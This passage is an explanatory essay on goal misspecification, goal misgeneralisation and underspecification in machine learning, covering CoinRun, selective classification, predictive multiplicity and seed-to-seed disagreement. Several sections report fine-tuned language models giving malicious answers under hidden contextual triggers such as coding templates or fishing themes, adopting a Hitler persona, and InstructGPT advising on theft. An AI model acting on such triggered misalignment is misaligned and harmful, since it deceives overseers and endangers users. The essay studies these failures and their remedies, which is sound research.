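The harder part of the dispute is whether the designers specified the goal correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says they did in CoinRun, because the agent gets a reward if and only if it collects the coin. Shah and colleagues likewise distinguish incorrect feedback from feedback that is correct but *underspecified*, meaning several goals fit it. They separate the designers' wishes, the blueprint they train with, and the resulting behaviour. A blueprint that departs from the wishes is a *misspecification*,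 and behaviour that departs from the blueprint is *goal misgeneralisation*. One of the CoinRun researchers applies this distinction to Soares's example in the comments. If an AI is rewarded for making people happy and does so with opiates, it is doing well on its training objective, so the fault is in the specification.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "specification", both of which give an accurate description of what happened. It can mean the CoinRun reward code, which determines the reward on any level, including levels with the coin in the middle. That specification was correct, and the agent departed from it. But the agent never received the code, only the rewards it produced on the training levels. If "specification" means those rewards, it was incomplete, and the agent did nothing that contradicted it.

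Even the first description is unavailable for the model trained on insecure code. The loss function compares the model's output with a recorded answer, and the training set has no recorded answer to "How do I make a quick buck?" The loss function therefore doesn't extend to that question, and the model's answer can depart only from what its developers wanted. The CoinRun researcher concedes part of this, calling it "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution.

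The source of the fault matters in practice. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, so that "be informative" fit the data as well as "be informative unless it does harm". But OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers. In that case the feedback was wrong, and more of it would have made things worse. "Misgeneralisation" is a reasonable name for a departure from what the designers meant, provided nobody takes it to imply that the data were adequate or that the network overlooked something in them.

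### More varied examples

The most direct remedy is to add examples on which the intended function and its rivals give different answers. A star in the top left corner rules out the position rule, and a coin in the middle of a level shows that going right is not enough. Each example adds information that the original training set lacked about what the designers intended.

To rule out a rival function, somebody first has to think of it. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. Both "book what Alice prefers" and "book a restaurant" fitted its training data, and hardly anyone would have thought to include a pandemic. Many other features of the world also stay fixed during training.

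Adding examples may also replace one unwanted rule with another. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when they instructed it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, it was 22.3%. The conversations rule out "act with malice towards people", but not "act with malice if the prompt resembles a coding task", which fits every example in the mixture.

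In another of their experiments, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to somebody bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to somebody bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Here the data support a rule that depends on fish. Adding safe recipes for other dishes would support that rule further, but adding safe fish recipes would count against it.

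Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations worked better. The model trained on insecure code then gave misaligned answers in 0.41% of cases with the Python instruction, and almost never without it.

### Explaining the examples in the prompt

Designers can also leave the answers unchanged and add an explanation to the training prompts. In Tan and colleagues' simplest experiment, every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, but they wanted the model to learn only the capitals. They added "You always speak in Spanish" to each training prompt and left it out after training. The trained model answered in English, still often in capitals. In this method, which they call *inoculation prompting*, the prompt names the unwanted behaviour, so the training examples are no longer evidence for it as a general habit.

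Training on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment, while the model still learned to write insecure code. The instruction worked equally well for a dataset of unpopular tastes and for one of answers that cheat on their tasks. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention any flaw in the code had no such effect, so the effect depended on what the prompt meant.

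With the extra sentence, the examples also fit the rule "behave this way when told to". Every example includes the instruction, so none of them requires the model to behave differently without it. The method therefore relies on what the model learned earlier about following instructions. Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model invented associations, such as that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

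However, the unwanted behaviour may remain available. Dubiński and colleagues applied the method to the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models then hardly ever called themselves Hitler unless given that instruction, when they did so almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, which means the opposite but uses mostly the same words. The educational control has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions came with an educational framing like that used in training, although GPT-4o barely did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that another study found the educational dataset somewhat harmful even in ordinary tests, and concludes that this control is a matter of degree.

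Stating the desired behaviour may not be enough either. Gopher's prompt included an instruction to give the value of an expression once all the variables were known, but the model still output the question "What's 6?"

### Extending the concept

Some researchers hope that a system could work out for itself how to extend a goal to new situations, an approach known as *concept extrapolation*. In CoinRun, it would have to notice that both "go to the coin" and "go right" explain its past rewards, and then recognise from new levels, without any rewards, that the two goals call for different actions. The new levels provide inputs on which the candidates differ, which the training set lacked, but they don't show which candidate the designers meant.

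The system would therefore need a reason to choose the coin. The designers could build in a preference for visible objects over directions, just as Geirhos and colleagues could have ruled out the position shortcut by using a *convolutional* network, which treats all parts of a picture alike. This preference would help if the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but it would do harm if they wanted the agent to reach the end of the level. Without it, somebody has to tell the system which goal the designers meant, which is easier once the system has found a level where the two goals require different behaviour.

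## What to conclude where the fitting functions disagree

A learner that can't find out what its designers meant can still avoid guessing. It can keep every function that fits the data, answer only where all of them give the same output, and otherwise abstain. This cautious standard counts an answer as justified if none of the remaining functions contradicts it. How many answers meet the standard depends on which functions the learner started with.

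### Unanimity on the nineteen numbers

The three examples leave only one linear function, f1, so a learner restricted to linear functions answers all nineteen inputs. If it may also use squares and cubes, the examples leave nineteen functions:

f(x) = x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), modulo 19,

one for each c from 0 to 18. Setting c = 0 gives f1, and c = 1 gives f2. At x = 0 the product of the three factors is 9, so as c increases the outputs are 0, 9, 18, 8 and so on, in steps of 9. Because 19 is prime, no output repeats until all nineteen have appeared. The same thing happens at every other unseen input, so this learner answers only at 4, 8 and 11.

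| Functions considered | Number that fit | Inputs answered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear functions | 1 | all 19 |
| f1 and the lookup table with default 0 | 2 | 0, 4, 8, 11 |
| f1 and f2 | 2 | 4, 8, 11 |
| Cubics | 19 | 4, 8, 11 |
| All functions | 288 quintillion | 4, 8, 11 |

If the learner with cubics gets one more example, f(0) = 0, then c must be 0, and it can answer everywhere.

The linear learner never abstains, but if the target is f2, it is wrong on sixteen inputs. Whether a learner abstains therefore depends on the chosen class, and a learner can appear confident just because it considered few alternatives.

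### How often a cautious learner abstains

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) call this method the *consistent selective strategy*. They measure its *coverage*, the probability that it answers a fresh input, and its error rate on the inputs it answers. They assume that the target belongs to the class and that the labels contain no mistakes. The target is then one of the functions that fit, so any unanimous answer is correct and the error rate is certain to be zero, even on inputs from a different distribution.

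A learner that answers only where all the fitting functions agree answers as many inputs as it can without risking an error. Where two of them disagree, any answer contradicts at least one, and that one may be the target.

The limits on coverage do need i.i.d. examples. For a class of |F| functions with two labels and m examples, the probability of abstaining on a fresh input is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

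(|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The corresponding limit on the true risk of a function that fits contains ln|F| instead of |F|. With 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, any function that fits has a true risk of at most 0.1%, but the cautious learner may abstain on up to 7% of inputs. With a million functions, the limit on risk is still below 0.2%, but the limit on abstention exceeds 100% and is therefore vacuous.

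The difference is so large because the learner can't answer if even one function disagrees with the rest. Suppose one of 1,000 boxes contains a prize, and each function in the class puts it in a different box. After opening 400 empty boxes, the learner still has 600 functions, one for each closed box, so it must abstain on every closed box. A learner that called all 600 empty would be wrong about only one.

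An infinite class can be easier, such as the class of rules "tasty if the softness is above t". If papayas with softness 2 and 3 were not tasty and those with softness 6 and 8 were, the threshold lies between 3 and 6, and the learner abstains only in that gap. A new papaya falls in the gap only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier papaya on its side. Among m + 1 papayas drawn at random, at most two are the closest on their side, so the chance of abstaining on a new papaya after seeing m is at most 2/(m + 1), or about 2% after 100 papayas.

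Straight lines that divide papayas by two features can be much worse. El-Yaniv and Wiener put the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with one label for each arc. Between any two neighbouring examples the arc sticks out slightly, and some line that fits all the examples cuts that part off. The learner therefore abstains on every unseen input, however many examples it has, even though any line that fits enough examples will have a low true risk. They prove that the coverage is useful for easier distributions, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

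A learner can check whether all the fitting functions agree on a new input without listing them. It adds the input to the training set with one label and looks for a function that fits, then does the same with the other label. If it finds one both times, it abstains. This test is efficient for linear classifiers. But a large neural network can fit random labels, so it could almost certainly fit either label on one more input, and the learner would abstain on almost every new input.

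The guarantee also changes if no function in the class is perfect. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) shows that, under a condition on the problem, a learner can then match the best function in the class on the inputs it answers, while abstaining on a share of inputs that shrinks with more data. Its answers can still be wrong where the best function is wrong. The method requires finding the function with the fewest training errors, which is often computationally hard, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximate it.

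### Learners that can say "I don't know"

An i.i.d. assumption is unrealistic when a learner's own behaviour affects what it sees next, as when a robot explores a building. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops this assumption. In its framework, an adversary chooses a target from a known class and then presents inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner must either give a sufficiently accurate output or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then sees the label. One inaccurate answer makes the run a failure. The probability of failure must be small, and the learner may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

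For a finite class and labels without noise, answering only when all remaining functions agree meets these conditions. Each "I don't know" results from a disagreement, and the label then rules out at least one function, so a class of |H| functions leads to at most |H| − 1 such answers. In one of the paper's examples, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. Ten regulars give 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a predictor needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times, although 1,024 different groups could turn up.

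The learner can also combine classes. Suppose it uses both the linear functions and the equally small class around f2, and the inputs arrive in the order 4, 8, 11, 0. It outputs "I don't know" at 4 and at 8. That leaves one function in each class, f1 and f2. Both give 11 at input 11, so the learner answers 11. At 0 they give different values, so the label rules out at least one.

If the learner had considered only linear functions, it would have predicted 0 at the input 0 instead of outputting "I don't know". Since it sees labels only after outputting "I don't know", it would never have received a label showing that the target was f2. The framework's guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs, but only if the learner's class contains the target.

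Avoiding every mistake can also require a learner to abstain very often. For rules of the form "x₁ and x₅ and x₉" on n yes-or-no features, a learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that is allowed no mistakes may have to say "I don't know" roughly 2^(n/2) times. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners that may make some mistakes and so need to abstain less often.

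### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Nobody can list every function a large network could learn that fits its training set, but one can train the network several times and compare the functions it learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many functions that do equally well on held-out examples. They found that these functions can behave very differently on other inputs.

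In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They changed only the *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On the usual test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the usual images poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

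D'Amour and colleagues also used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in more varied settings. Two copies disagreed on 16.0% of the ImageNet test images and on 50.9% of the ObjectNet ones. Part of this increase comes from the choice of classes, since the copies disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet images in classes that ObjectNet also contains.

For their medical case, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. Their scores varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 standard test images, by a margin that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for each familiar camera, but their reliability differed clearly on the new one.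 A hospital with the new camera could therefore get a better or worse system depending on the random starting weights, and the standard test would not have shown the difference.

### Predictions that depend on the choice of model

Even on the training examples themselves, models with similar error rates can give different answers. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from a baseline model and consider all *competing models*, those whose training error is at most ε higher. They define two measures:

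- *Ambiguity* is the share of examples for which at least one competing model contradicts the baseline.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if one replaced the baseline with a single competing model.

In their small example, 100 people fall into four equal groups according to two yes-or-no features, and the outcome occurs only in the groups with exactly one "yes". No linear classifier can get all four groups right. These four each get one group wrong:

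| Features | Outcome | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| no, yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes, no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes, yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

Any two of the four classifiers differ on 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100% because, on every group, each classifier disagrees with at least one other, so a learner that answered only when all four agreed would never answer.

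Marx and colleagues then looked at data collected by the news organisation ProPublica on whether criminal defendants in the United States would reoffend. They used linear classifiers and computed both measures exactly instead of sampling models. One model that was 1% less accurate than the best model gave different predictions from it for more than 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

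*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that ambiguity is also the share of cases left without a prediction if we abstain whenever competing models conflict. For the ProPublica data, this rule would leave nearly half of the defendants without a prediction. That may be the right result, since their predictions depend on an arbitrary choice between almost equally accurate models.

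A more accurate baseline leaves less room for this. When two models give different yes-or-no answers, one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the baseline errs on 5% of examples and its competitors on at most 6%, replacing it with one of them changes at most 11% of the predictions. Ambiguity can be much higher, because different competitors may contradict the baseline on different people.

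### Language models with the same test loss

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, argue that even a perfect test score does not determine how a language model behaves. They trained small transformers on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb", which satisfy two rules: there are as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the models beginnings such as "abaa", which break the second rule. A model can still satisfy the first rule by adding two b's, but no training or test string starts this way, so the test loss doesn't depend on what the model adds.

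| Training | Test loss | Completions with equal numbers of a's and b's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strings only | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Plus rule-breaking beginnings with unequal completions | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Plus rule-breaking beginnings with equal completions | 0.0199 | 83% |

The last two kinds of model received extra examples, so they show which functions can have nearly the same loss, not which ones ordinary training produces. But the ordinary models also varied, with the share of equal completions ranging from 34% to 63% across twenty seeds.

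Functions that fit almost equally well can also disagree on prompts that are possible but very rare. Reizinger and colleagues consider a simplified model of text in which a predictor can learn a task from worked examples in its prompt. They construct a second predictor that matches the first except after prompts with n examples, where it gives the wrong answer. These prompts become exponentially rarer as n grows, so the difference in loss can be made as small as one likes. They prove only that such a predictor exists. Real language models do learn from examples in their prompts, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to inductive bias.

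Larger models can differ between runs too, as some did in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code.

### Estimating error without labels

If copies of a network disagree about an input, at least one of them is wrong. The rate of disagreement on unlabelled inputs might therefore indicate how often a network errs, though in principle the two rates can be far apart. Two copies that each err on 10% of inputs could disagree on as many as 20%, or on none if they make the same mistakes.

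Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that the rate at which two trained networks disagree is often nearly equal to their test error. They trained each pair on the same images, from datasets including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and varied only the starting weights or the order of the examples. The test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement, so a disagreement of 10% would suggest an error of 10% to 13%.

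They also prove when the two rates must be equal on average. Suppose that, for a certain kind of photograph, 80% of training runs produce a network that answers "car" and 20% one that answers "bicycle". Two random networks then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If 80% of these photographs really show cars, a random network errs with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The rates match because the networks' votes are *calibrated*, meaning that an answer with 80% of the votes is right 80% of the time. If only half of the photographs showed cars, the disagreement would still be 32%, but the error would be 50%.

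Calibration can fail when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly equalled error for most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

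Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular as a guarantee. It is meant to make labels for new data unnecessary, but checking that the votes are calibrated on that data requires labels. We also cannot assume that calibration carries over from the old data. They found that calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, even on inputs from the original distribution, so the estimate is least reliable when the predicted error is high.

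### When all the copies are wrong

The main objection to relying on agreement is that copies of a network share an architecture, a training method and a training set, so they make many of the same mistakes. In the nineteen-number case, if the target is f2, a learner that always returns f1 has a disagreement rate of zero on the unseen inputs and an error rate of 100%.

We can calculate a minimum for such shared mistakes from D'Amour and colleagues' figures. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 agreed on 49.1% of the ObjectNet images, but a single copy was right on only 25.9%. Both copies therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 23.2% of the images, nearly half of those they agreed on. The table gives the same calculation for the other cases. BiT is a larger network first trained on another collection of images, and all 30 of its copies started from the same trained weights.

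| Network | Images | Error | Disagreement | Agreed answers that were wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% | 47% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% | 8% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% | 30% |

In every row, the disagreement is well below the error. Someone with only unlabelled ObjectNet images who used disagreement to estimate error would have expected BiT to get about a quarter of them wrong, but it got nearly half wrong.

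D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from *structural* failures, in which the wrong rule does better on the training data. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. A network that uses the ink does better on held-out images than one that ignores it, so every copy will tend to use it. The copies may all classify an unmarked cancer as harmless.

None of this contradicts the zero error rate that El-Yaniv and Wiener proved, because their strategy requires agreement among all the functions that fit the training set, in a class that contains the target. A handful of trained networks is only a small sample of those functions, biased by training. But requiring agreement among all the fitting functions that a large network could compute would mean abstaining on almost all new inputs. Anyone who uses agreement between trained networks to answer more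 inputs is therefore relying on the networks' inductive bias.

### Making the copies disagree

Retraining with a new seed leaves it to chance whether the copies differ in a useful way. Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn's method, *diversify and disambiguate*, makes them differ deliberately. It trains several classifiers to fit the labelled examples while giving statistically independent answers on new, unlabelled inputs. Somebody then labels a few of the new inputs, and the method keeps the classifier that does best on them.

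In the example of the stars and moons, shape and position always go together in the training pictures, so a classifier can use either. Suppose both shapes appear equally often in each of the four corners in the new pictures. If one classifier uses shape and another uses position, their answers are independent and differ on half of the new pictures. Asking for independent answers is better than asking for opposite ones, because a classifier that always contradicted the shape classifier on the new pictures would just be using shape with the labels reversed.

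The classifiers' disagreements also show which labels are worth asking for. Both classifiers give the same answer for a star in the top right corner, so labelling it can't help to choose between them. Labelling a star in the top left corner does help, and that one label is enough if neither classifier makes mistakes in applying its rule. People label it "star" if they want the network to go by shape, and "moon" if they want it to go by position.

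This reduces the number of labels needed, but it still depends on suitable inputs. If the new pictures have the same arrangement as the old ones, two classifiers that both fit the training set well cannot give independent answers on the new pictures. With only two classifiers, the method may also miss a third rule, such as counting white pixels. In the nineteen-number case, two learners trained to differ might return f1 and f2. A label of 0 or 9 at x = 0 would rule out one of them, while a label of 5 would show that the target was neither.
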